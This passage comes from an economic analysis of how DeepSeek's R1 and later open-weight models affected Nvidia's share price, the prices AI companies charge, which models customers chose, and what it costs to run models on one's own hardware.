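Interest rates cannot explain the fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 4.62 to 4.52 per cent as investors moved money into bonds. Lower yields normally reduce the return that investors require from shares, which raises share prices. DeepSeek may still have raised the return they required from AI companies by making those companies look riskier. In the formula, a higher r lowers the price, as does a lower g.

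### Why the reaction took a week

The simplest explanation is that few investors noticed at first. Shares sometimes react to old news when it reaches a wider audience, as happened with EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. Its shares closed at about $12 on a Friday in May 1998. That Sunday the New York Times ran an article on cancer drugs that EntreMed might develop, and on Monday the shares opened at $85 and closed near $52. Nature and the Times had reported the research more than five months earlier, yet the price stayed above $30 for the next three weeks.

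DeepSeek's cost estimate was old news in much the same way. But Nvidia was one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and it is harder to believe that the dozens of professional analysts who followed it all missed something important. Investors also learned several new things about DeepSeek between 20 and 27 January, whereas the EntreMed article contained nothing new. R1 was a better model than V3, and people outside DeepSeek had time to test it in its first week. Taboga notes that most of the price movement came after figures on the app's use and outside analyses had circulated. Some of the delay may have been investors sensibly waiting for confirmation.

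Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts that mentioned DeepSeek by 17 groups of users on the social network Bluesky. Discussion rose slightly after 20 January in the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. In most other groups it hardly changed until 27 January, the day of Nvidia's record loss.

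Huynh and colleagues also tried to separate people who came to the topic through accounts they followed from those who came to it from outside the network, for example through the news. They measured the outside influence by looking at users who followed nobody then discussing DeepSeek. Among economists, such users started posting about it on 27 January at 342 times their usual rate, against 19 times for AI researchers. Posts then spread from user to user less strongly among the economists. The comparison of rates exaggerates the difference somewhat, since economists had hardly mentioned DeepSeek before and almost any interest would have been a large multiple. Still, the results fit a picture in which specialists knew about R1 early and told each other, while most other people heard about it from the news a week later.

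These posts cannot show that attention caused the fall. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the start of the event partly because share prices fell that day, and discussion in most groups peaked more than a day later. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that US Google searches for DeepSeek peaked on 28 January, the day after the fall. Much of the attention was therefore a result of the fall. Bluesky users are also not a representative sample of the people who trade Nvidia shares.

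Emanuel's essay reached investors before the market opened. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which quotes MarketWatch at length, reports that two prominent technology investors, Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant, shared it with a combined 4.4 million followers on X. A thread that linked to it had over 13 million views. Emanuel noticed that many of his readers were in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, and guessed that they were employees who then sold their shares. He had no trading records to confirm this, and many people in San Jose don't work for Nvidia. SoftBank and Japanese chip-equipment makers had also fallen by 5 to 8 per cent before trading began in New York, so selling by Nvidia's employees can explain at most part of the day's losses.

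Of the possible explanations, the app's success best fits the timing of the fall. The app reached first place on a Sunday, and US investors could first react the next morning. People without technical knowledge could also judge the model for themselves by comparing its answers with ChatGPT's, which is much easier than assessing an estimate of chip-hours in a technical report. But using the app did not reveal how much DeepSeek had spent on training, and a popular free app needs a lot of chips to run. On the day of the fall, DeepSeek restricted new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks", according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). The app's popularity was good evidence that R1 was useful, but it gave little reason to expect demand for Nvidia's products to fall.

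The fall may have been larger because Nvidia was a crowded position, meaning that many investors had made the same bet. When such a bet goes wrong, they all want to sell at once and find few buyers. Nvidia's share price had risen from less than $20 to more than $140 in under two years, and seven technology companies had produced over half of the S&P 500's total return in 2024. In Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development*, Steve Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, attributed part of the reaction to complacency among investors. This is an opinion, and better evidence would come from records of who held the shares, how much they had borrowed to buy them and who sold.

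Price changes provide an indirect test. If crowding were the main cause, the shares that had risen most should have fallen most, whatever business the companies were in. Vistra and Constellation fit this prediction, but Palantir does not. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, had gained 340 per cent in 2024, the most of any company in the S&P 500, yet it fell only 4.4 per cent. A company's dependence on sales to data centres seems to have mattered more than how popular its shares had been. Crowding also explains the timing poorly, because investors held much the same shares on 21 January as on 27 January.

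The evidence suggests that specialists understood R1 within days, that the app and the press brought it to everyone else over one weekend, and that heavy selling of popular shares may then have added to the losses. The Stargate announcement probably also hid some of the early reaction, because it came on the first trading day after R1's release and pushed AI shares up just when the release might have pushed them down.

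### What event studies found

Financial economists try to isolate the effect of news with an event study. They first estimate how a share usually moves with the market, then treat the difference between its actual and its expected return as the effect of the event. This difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event. *Delay, deny, and defend*, a study of health insurers' share prices after a shooting, used the period from 200 to 30 trading days before the shooting.

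Suppose that Nvidia usually moved twice as much as the market and that its α was close to zero. With the market down 1.5 per cent, Nvidia's expected fall would be 3 per cent. It fell 17 per cent, so its abnormal return was −14 per cent. To judge whether this could be chance, researchers compare it with the share's abnormal returns on ordinary days. If these were typically about 3 per cent in either direction, an abnormal return of −14 per cent would be far outside the usual range.

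The method is less suited to a company as large as Nvidia, because Nvidia's own fall caused much of the fall in the index. Subtracting the market's return therefore removes some of the effect the study is supposed to measure. Most of the S&P 500 rose that day, so Nvidia's abnormal loss would have been larger against an index without AI companies.

Researchers also have to choose a window, the set of days over which they add up abnormal returns. A short window may miss part of a delayed reaction, while a long one includes unrelated news. Alkhairi (2026) studied 11 of the largest US technology companies from ten trading days before the release to ten days after. That window includes the Stargate announcement, Microsoft's and Meta's quarterly results, and a Federal Reserve interest-rate decision, all of which could move these shares. With only 11 companies, their effects do not average out.

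Zhao's working paper used a much larger sample and tested instead whether companies that use AI gained from the release. Zhao measured how often each US company had mentioned generative AI in its earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. More than half never had, and Zhao compared these with the 733 that had, leaving out companies that sell AI models or the hardware for them. Zhao measured returns from 21 to 28 January and, in calculating expected returns, also allowed for differences in company size and in how cheap the shares were.

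The companies that had talked about generative AI did 1.2 per cent better than the others. Zhao values this at about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia alone lost on 27 January. The effect was larger for companies that were short of money and for those with more reason to keep their data away from outside AI providers. Both results fit the idea that investors valued a free model that companies could run themselves. AI suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent.

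That average looks small next to Nvidia's 17 per cent, partly because it includes companies that depended less on AI, and partly because it covers six trading days that include the gains after Stargate and the rebound on 28 January. Even Nvidia fell by only about 6 per cent over those six days, despite its record one-day loss during that period.

The gain of 1.2 per cent is less certain than one would expect from a sample of 733 companies, because they all went through the same week. Anything else that favoured companies interested in AI that week would produce the same result. Zhao checked for other causes and found no similar gain among companies that had talked about tariffs, or among the AI users in the days before the release. The result also held in a three-day window ending on 28 January, which leaves out the Stargate announcement. The gain did not reverse over the following month,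 which is evidence against it being only brief excitement.

### What one day can prove

The pattern of gains and losses on 27 January is strong evidence that news about AI moved prices. Vistra lost over a quarter of its value while Duke Energy rose, and other news would not explain that difference. Trump had threatened Colombia with tariffs on Sunday, and investors were waiting for company results and decisions on interest rates. Taboga is more cautious and describes the falls without estimating how much of them DeepSeek caused. He adds that they are not even an upper limit on its effect, because good news in the same days could have offset part of it.

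It is hard to say which part of the news mattered most. Investors heard over one weekend that a leading model was cheap to train and use, that it was Chinese, and that anyone could download it. Some also read Emanuel's arguments about competing chips, which had little to do with DeepSeek. The losses among chip and power companies suggest that investors doubted future demand for computing, but any of these facts could have raised those doubts. A closed American model with the same training cost might have had a similar effect on Nvidia.

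OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from free model weights, were private, so no share price showed how investors thought R1 had affected them. Microsoft's shares fell only 2.1 per cent, but its stake in OpenAI was a small part of its business. The day's prices therefore provide a good deal of evidence about expected demand for chips, but very little about whether open-weight models would take customers from closed ones.

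Comparing many releases gets around some of these problems, because unrelated news differs from one release to the next. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the five trading days after a release, the shares that respond most to AI developments did 1.7 per cent better than those that respond least. The difference was 0.9 per cent after adjustment for other known influences on returns, though this figure is only weakly significant. These results suggest that new models have usually been good news for AI shares. Björkegren compared releases in a similar way to study bond yields, and Taboga compared DeepSeek with Kimi K3, which cost much more to use and hit rival Chinese developers hardest.

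Share prices are also not enough to establish whether investors were right. The fall on 27 January reflected a change in what they expected of Nvidia, and the next day's rebound partly reversed it before anyone had new figures on chip sales. Nvidia's return to its old price in June does not prove that the fall was a mistake, because by then investors had several more months of results and much unrelated news to consider. Judging whether cheaper models reduce demand for chips requires data on what customers bought afterwards.

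## How downloadable models limit what AI companies can charge

OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices since January 2025, and customers' choice of models, are more direct evidence than share prices of how much free weights hurt closed developers. Free weights hold prices down because they let many companies sell the same model.

### How competition among hosts creates a ceiling

A developer that keeps its model's weights private sets the price, and cloud partners that also sell the model don't normally undercut it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted five sellers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, including three regional services from Google, and all five charged the same price. DeepSeek's V3, which anyone can download, had 16 hosts. An outside host has no training costs to recover and can't stop other companies from offering the same model.

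Suppose running an open-weight model costs a host $0.40 per million tokens, including the chips, and five hosts each charge $1. A host that cuts its price to $0.90 wins customers from the other four and still makes money. The others have the same reason to cut, so the price falls until it is slightly above cost, say $0.50.

Now add a closed seller with a better model that also costs $0.40 to run. Its customers can always go to a host instead, so the most it can charge any of them is

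highest closed price = open price + value of the closed model's advantages

The advantages can be better answers, convenience, or not having to switch. Suppose ten customers each use a billion tokens a month. The better model is worth an extra $5 per million tokens to two of them, because mistakes in their work are expensive, and an extra $0.50 to the other eight. The closed seller could charge just under $1, keep all ten customers and earn almost $6,000 a month before training costs. If it charged just under $5.50 instead, it would lose eight customers to the hosts but earn almost $10,200 from the remaining two. At this more profitable price, the seller handles only 20 per cent of the tokens but receives about 73 per cent of what the ten customers spend.

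If a new open-weight model halved the closed model's advantage for everyone, the best price would fall to just under $3 and the monthly profit would fall by half, to about $5,200, even though the seller's share of tokens would stay at 20 per cent. A company can also lose most of the traffic and still keep most of the revenue. In practice, closed developers also sell cheaper models to customers like the other eight. Taboga gives the example of Anthropic, whose range runs from Fable through Opus and Sonnet to Haiku.

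Actual prices roughly fit this account. In the summer of 2025, closed models on the marketplace OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million input tokens and open models $0.23, weighted by use. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the gap to competition among hosts. But they had no data on what each model cost to run, and open models may be cheaper partly because they are smaller and need less computing. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of their prices. The similar prices that different hosts charge for the same model are better evidence of competition.

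### How close a substitute the open models are

How much AI companies can charge for closed models depends on how good the free alternative is. Epoch AI measures this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, open-weight models lagged by four months and scored 8 points lower, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

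This method favours open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If an open model had to score higher outright, the lag would lengthen to six months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the lag was not shrinking in early 2026.

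The gap may have shrunk since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at five points on the same index on 1 September. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and counted the days since a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, counting from the release of o1-preview. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November 2026. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a stronger open-weight release.

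The lag also varies by task. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI found open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind in a spatial reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a shorter cybersecurity lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

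These figures may understate the true gap because closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A comparison of what laboratories can build should add such delays to the lag. The delays matter much less for prices, since customers cannot buy an unreleased model. However, a laboratory with a stronger model in reserve can respond quickly to a rival. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index. Taboga found no public evidence, though, that laboratories hold models back for this purpose.

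A more serious objection, where prices are concerned, is that test scores may overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI reports that these models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in the comparison by Cloutier and colleagues, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the limits of the tests and partly to the products Anthropic had built around its model.

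Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, doubts that any single number can describe the gap. Closed laboratories are moving into work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where good public training data is scarcer than it is for coding, and Lambert expects open models to struggle there. Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They divide the field's history into three periods and find that the time open models took to match the first leading closed model roughly halved with each one, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and then 4.8 months for models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Three periods are very little data for predicting a fourth, and the result depends on the choice of models and tests.

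Open-weight models are close enough to closed models for many tasks, but customers with hard or unusual work may still find a large difference. Those are the customers from whom a seller of closed models can earn a high margin.

### What happened to prices after R1

OpenAI's prices for reasoning models fell sharply in 2025. On 31 January, 11 days after DeepSeek's R1 came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. In June it cut the price of the full o3 model by 80 per cent, to $2 and $8. GPT-5, released in August, was a much stronger model than o1-preview but cost a twelfth as much for input and a sixth as much for output.

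| Model | Date of price | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | January 2025 | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January 2025 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | November 2025 | 1.25 | 10.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 10.00 | 50.00 |

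R1 can explain only part of OpenAI's price cuts. OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini in December 2024, before R1's release, so it did not develop them in response, though R1 may have influenced their prices. Costs were also already falling. At Amodei's rough rate of fourfold a year, the cost of a given level of performance would have fallen about three and a half times in the 11 months between o1-preview and GPT-5. OpenAI cut its prices by more than that, which suggests that it also accepted a lower markup or found larger savings than usual. It was competing with Google and Anthropic as well as DeepSeek, and we cannot tell from the prices alone how much pressure came from each.

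A cleaner test would be whether closed developers cut the price of an existing model soon after a strong open-weight release. Nagle and Yue found that prices within model families stayed fairly constant from May to September 2025, although two strong Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, came out in July. OpenAI did cut the price of o3 in those months, but prices did not fall generally. Nagle and Yue think that cheap open models probably restrain closed prices, but their data are not a direct test of this.

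Prices did not keep falling, either. By July 2026 OpenAI charged four times as much for input to GPT-5.6 Sol as it had for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost over three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in January 2025, although Fable is a higher-tier product. In the worked example, too, a seller with a clear lead earns more by charging its most demanding customers a high price than by matching the hosts' prices.

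Closed developers have competed harder at lower prices. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the strongest model available at each budget per task, from 1 per cent to three times the cost of using GPT-5. An open-weight model was strongest at 41 per cent of budgets in June 2026, but at only 3 per cent by the end of October. This analysis comes from a software company's blog and does not cover what each developer earned. It also counts a closed model as the best even if an open one is almost as good. Still, if the result is right, someone choosing purely on price and test scores in late 2026 would usually have picked a closed model. Closed developers may have made these cheap models to keep customers from leaving for open ones, or they may have become more efficient.

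R1 probably made reasoning models cheaper sooner than they would otherwise have been. The evidence is too thin to put a number on it.

### What customers chose

Nagle and Yue studied daily OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens and brought in about 96 per cent of the revenue, at around six times the price of open models. (The summer averages of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones give a ratio of eight because Nagle and Yue calculated them differently.) In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek's, the highest-earning open models, brought in $76,000.

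Quality explains only some of this. On the science test GPQA, the open models in use scored on average about 90 per cent as high as the closed ones. Some closed models were worse and more expensive than an open alternative. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and programming tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. After allowing for price and test scores, Nagle and Yue estimate that open models got 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed ones.

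They then calculated what would happen if every customer of such an outclassed closed model moved to a better and cheaper open one. Average prices would fall by about 70 per cent. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving would be $24.8 billion in 2025. The calculation considers only price and test scores and leaves out the cost of switching, so the figure is neither a forecast nor a measure of pure waste. Nagle and Yue interpret it as a measure of how much customers value everything else, including habit. They also point out that some customers could have saved money by moving to a newer closed model.

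By mid-2026 the balance on OpenRouter had changed completely. Taboga estimates weekly use of the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four leading US laboratories:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four laboratories' closed models, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
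| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share hardly changed between the week of R1's release and the same week a year later. Almost all of the fall came in the next six months, when their volume nearly tripled and everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. Over the whole period, the volume of their closed models grew nearly fortyfold. They lost share because the market grew even faster, and the number of tokens they handled never fell from one date in the table to the next.

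The remaining 77 per cent includes closed models from other companies as well as open-weight models. A separate count in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, which classifies models by whether their weights are public, found that open-weight models had 69.1 per cent of the traffic it could classify in mid-2026. In December 2025, *State of AI* had described a share of roughly 30 per cent as the equilibrium, but that share lasted only a few months. The same study does show that open models kept their gains after the first weeks of a release, which suggests that customers were using them for regular work and not just trying them out.

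It is hard to credit R1 with this shift, because most customers stayed with closed models for a year after its release. They moved when open models became good at the work they were paying the most for. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and contrast it with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Their claim about R1 is an exaggeration, given that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 together made up over half of open-model traffic on OpenRouter in early 2025.

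### Why OpenRouter is not the whole market

Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market for model access in 2025. Its customers are unusual because they chose a service designed for switching between models. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenRouter's data exclude those purchases, along with subscriptions to ChatGPT and similar products. These omissions make closed models look less popular than they are. The data also exclude local deployment and traffic that customers send straight to a host, which makes open models look less popular than they are. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, nearly five times OpenRouter's total for late July.

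Vercel, which provides tools for web developers, runs a similar service. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the open-weight share of the service's traffic rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026. The shift was therefore probably not limited to OpenRouter. However, Vercel's customers are also developers who can change models easily, so its figures are weak evidence about the rest of the market.

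Anthropic was adding revenue at a record pace while its share of OpenRouter's tokens was shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues put its annualised revenue, meaning its current rate of sales extended over a year, at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Taboga cites a figure of $300 million for Moonshot in June, less than a two-hundredth as much. Moonshot's figure understates what its open models earn, because hosts keep the money they make from running its weights.

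The two findings are compatible. If closed tokens still cost six times as much as open ones, closed models would earn about 73 per cent of the revenue from 30.9 per cent of the tokens. This is only an illustration, since the price ratio may have changed since 2025, but it shows why token shares are a poor guide to who is earning money.

### What slows switching

Changing models can be as simple as changing a name in a program, but it usually takes more work for a company that has built a product around one model. The company has written instructions to suit that model, connected the model to databases and other software, set permissions, and tested the whole system. It must check all of this again with a new model. Nagle told Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, that switching may be cheaper in the long run but is costly at first.

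Whether switching to a downloadable model saves money depends largely on how much a company spends. At a sixth of the price, a company with a monthly bill of $100,000 would save about $83,000 a month and recover a migration cost of $500,000 in six months. A company with a monthly bill of $1,000 would need two years to recover a migration cost of $20,000, and by then both models would be obsolete. The heaviest users are therefore likely to move first.

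Taboga cites a CNBC report that the startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars. Larger companies have also adopted Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees.

Many companies divide their work between models instead. Dhruv Amin, a co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin most of the work companies give to AI agents is not hard enough to need a frontier model. Dheeraj Pandey, the chief executive of DevRev, which makes customer-support software, said open-weight models were almost as accurate as frontier models on the business tasks in DevRev's own benchmark. Both run companies that pay for models, so they have a reason to look for cheap ones, but neither gave figures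 for how much work they had moved. Splitting the work leaves companies that sell closed models with the difficult requests, for which they can charge more.

For banks, hospitals and public bodies, the obstacle is often legal. They need a supplier that will commit to handling data in agreed ways, keeping records for auditors and accepting liability if something goes wrong. Taboga points out that a downloaded file comes with none of these commitments. A host can make some of them. Nagle compares hosts to Red Hat, which built its business on supporting the free operating system Linux and took on much of the risk for its customers. Closed developers have a head start in trust, but keeping their weights secret doesn't make them the only companies able to sign such contracts.

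Chinese models raise a further concern, because Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. This is a strong reason not to send confidential text to a service run by DeepSeek or Moonshot. The concern is much smaller when the same weights run on a US host's machines or the customer's own, because the text never reaches the developer. Nagle and Yue met organisations that did not know this difference and worried that foreign agents could intercept what they asked a model running locally. Better information would remove that worry, though customers would still have to check the model itself for flaws or hidden behaviour.

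Closed models' prices are therefore likely to lose some of their protection as customers learn more and hosts offer better contracts. Lambert thinks that if models' progress in programming levels off, there could be little difference left between them, and much of the closed laboratories' business revenue could depend on customer relationships, inertia and better products. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to become extremely profitable, because he thinks they will keep finding new uses in which they lead. Inertia alone would do little to keep customers from leaving when other services make switching easy. One such service, OpenRouter, charges a 5.5 per cent fee for access to hundreds of models through one interface, and the payments company Stripe bought it in August 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion.

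## How much AI can run on a user's own hardware

Hosts and closed developers compete for the same customers, and both lose a sale when someone runs a model on their own machine. Few people could do this with R1 in January 2025, because the full model needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. By late 2026 Apple and Nvidia were selling desktop computers for running models locally, and some commentators thought local AI could make most data centres unnecessary.

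### How much memory a model needs

A machine needs enough memory to hold all of a model's weights:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A byte is 8 bits, so R1 needs 671 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight and about 336 GB at 4 bits. Kimi K3 is about four times as large and needs roughly 1,400 GB even at 4 bits. The machine also needs memory for the data the model stores about the conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

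Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software gives each small group of weights its own scale, much as DeepSeek did in training, and rounds each weight to the nearest of those values. If 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, each weight takes 4.25 bits including its share of the scale, and R1 needs about 356 GB.

The rounding makes a model somewhat worse. For *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, measured the loss in eight models. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 54.5 per cent at 16 bits, 52.0 at 8 bits and 49.0 at 4 bits. The other models also lost about 2.5 percentage points at each step. Going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5.

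Saad-Falcon and colleagues advise users to prefer a larger model at 4 bits to a smaller one at 16 bits. Their example, which compares Qwen3-14B at 4 bits (7 GB) with Qwen3-4B at 16 bits (8 GB), supports this only weakly. The larger model came out ahead by 49.0 to 48.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance even with 10,000 questions.

An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB of memory, which limits it to very small models. At the high end, Apple and Nvidia now sell desktop machines in which the processor and the graphics chip share one large memory. Apple advertised the Mac Studio it announced in August 2026 as a desktop for on-device AI. Tsai's *Mac Studio 2026* (2026) collects its prices, and MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Chip and 512GB of RAM* (2026) covers the largest version, due in late October. The blog post *Small Is Beautiful (Updated 2x)* (2026) gives prices for Nvidia's machines.

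| Machine | Memory | Price | Most weights that fit at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | Under $2,500 in 2025, without the computer | 64 billion |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | About $5,200 | 256 billion |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra chip | 96 GB | $5,499 | 192 billion |
| The same with more memory | 256 GB | About $9,500 | 512 billion |
| The same with the most memory | 512 GB | Well above $10,000 | 1,024 billion |
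| Nvidia DGX Station | 748 GB | $94,012 | 1,496 billion |

The last column is an upper limit, because the conversation and the operating system also use memory. R1 fits only on the two largest machines, and Kimi K3 fits on none of the machines listed. However, buyers can connect several Mac Studios by cable. Three with 512 GB each would barely hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits and would cost well over $30,000.

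### How fast it can run

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to use. To produce one token, the machine has to read every weight that the token uses, and for a single user this reading normally takes longer than the arithmetic. The highest possible speed is

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights used per token × bytes per weight)

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read in a second. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits. A machine with a bandwidth of 800 GB a second can therefore produce at most 43 tokens a second, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take it about two minutes. If R1 used all 671 billion weights for every token, the limit would be 2.4 tokens a second and the wait about 35 minutes. Mixtures of experts thus suit local machines with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth.

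Bandwidth differs even more than memory between cheap and expensive hardware. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list 60 GB a second for the iPhone 16 Pro, 546 for Apple's M4 Max chip and 8,000 for Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip.

Real speeds fall short of the limit. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026), a blog post, reports up to 79 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's largest open-weight model, on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip. The model uses only about 5 billion weights per token, so even the older M4 Max could in theory reach about 200 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower partly because the machine also has to read stored data about the conversation and some of the model's weights take more than 4 bits.

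### What a million local tokens cost

Novaknown gives a price of $6,699 for a MacBook that runs gpt-oss-120b. If it lasts three years, or 94.6 million seconds, and produces 79 tokens a second without a break, it will write about 7.5 billion tokens. The cost of the machine per million tokens is then

$6,699 ÷ 7,474 million tokens = about $0.90 per million

Hardly anyone uses a laptop this way. The purchase price stays the same however little the owner uses the machine, so the cost per token rises quickly as use falls:

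| Use of the laptop | Tokens in three years | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never idle | 7.5 billion | $0.90 |
| 25 per cent of the time | 1.9 billion | $3.59 |
| 5 per cent of the time | 374 million | $17.93 |
| 50,000 tokens a day | 55 million | $122 |

Even 5 per cent is heavy use, since it means 72 minutes of continuous writing a day, or about 340,000 tokens. The last row corresponds to a hundred 500-token answers a day, which is still a lot for one person. Electricity adds only about 10 cents per million tokens at typical US household prices, because generating them takes three and a half hours and, at an assumed 150 watts, uses about half a kilowatt-hour.

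The fairest comparison is with a host selling the same model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list OpenRouter's August 2025 prices for gpt-oss-120b as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The laptop's output is more expensive than the host's even if the laptop runs nonstop. Someone who used 50,000 output tokens a day, and about as many input tokens, would pay a host around $40 over three years.

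The result is similar for a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash. In August 2026 Alibaba announced a hosted price of $0.16 per million input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens, according to TWiT's *Get on the Butter Box* (2026). The open-weight version has about 176 billion weights, which take up 88 GB at 4 bits and fit on a DGX Spark. To match the hosted price for output, a $5,200 Spark would have to generate 117 tokens a second nonstop for three years.

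These sums slightly overstate the relative cost of running AI locally. A host also charges for input, which can be most of the text when a model works through long documents, although a laptop needs time to process input too. The laptop will also have some resale value. Most importantly, many people would have bought a good computer anyway, so local AI costs them only the electricity and any extra memory. At 10 cents per million tokens, a machine they already own is cheaper than a host.

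The laptop compares much better with closed models on cost. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in late 2025, and at that price the MacBook would pay for itself if its owner used it 9 per cent of the time. But GPT-5 is a stronger model than gpt-oss-120b, and a customer willing to accept the weaker model could get it from a host for less than OpenAI's price. Competition among hosts therefore limits the savings from running AI locally, and also limits what closed developers can charge.

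### Why data centres are usually cheaper

A chip serving one user reads the model's weights from memory for every token and uses each weight only once per read, so most of its arithmetic capacity is idle. A data centre can batch requests from many users. The chip then reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of every request that needs it, so serving dozens of users together takes far fewer memory reads than serving them separately.

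Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the effect of batching, or processing several requests at once, on a B200 chip running Qwen3-8B. Going from one request at a time to 64 raised the chip's power draw from 255 to 883 watts but cut the energy used per query from 6,449 to 548 joules. These figures imply that the chip answered about 41 times as many queries an hour, and that each answer took a little over one and a half times as long. For gpt-oss-120b, batching raised the number of correct answers per joule nearly twentyfold.

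A laptop user rarely needs to run 64 requests at once. Data-centre chips are also idle less often, because people in other time zones use them at night. Even with one request at a time, the B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as Apple's M4 Max running the same models. Hosts pay for buildings, cooling and staff, but they spread these costs over many customers.

### When owning the hardware pays

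A company with a heavy, steady load can get some of the same advantages. A DGX Station would have to produce about 450 tokens a second around the clock for three years to match R1's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens. That is more than one person could use, but an office whose staff and software agents share the machine might use that much, and it could batch their requests. Hosts now offer some newer models for less than R1's launch price, so the company would have to use the machine even more to save money today.

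A laptop may be a better buy than a fixed-price subscription for someone who keeps an agent working all night on fairly simple tasks, because a laptop has no usage limits. ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan costs $7,200 over three years, more than the MacBook, and Novaknown reports that OpenAI halved the plan's usage allowance in 2026 without lowering the price. Pro subscribers do, however, get much stronger models than a laptop can run.

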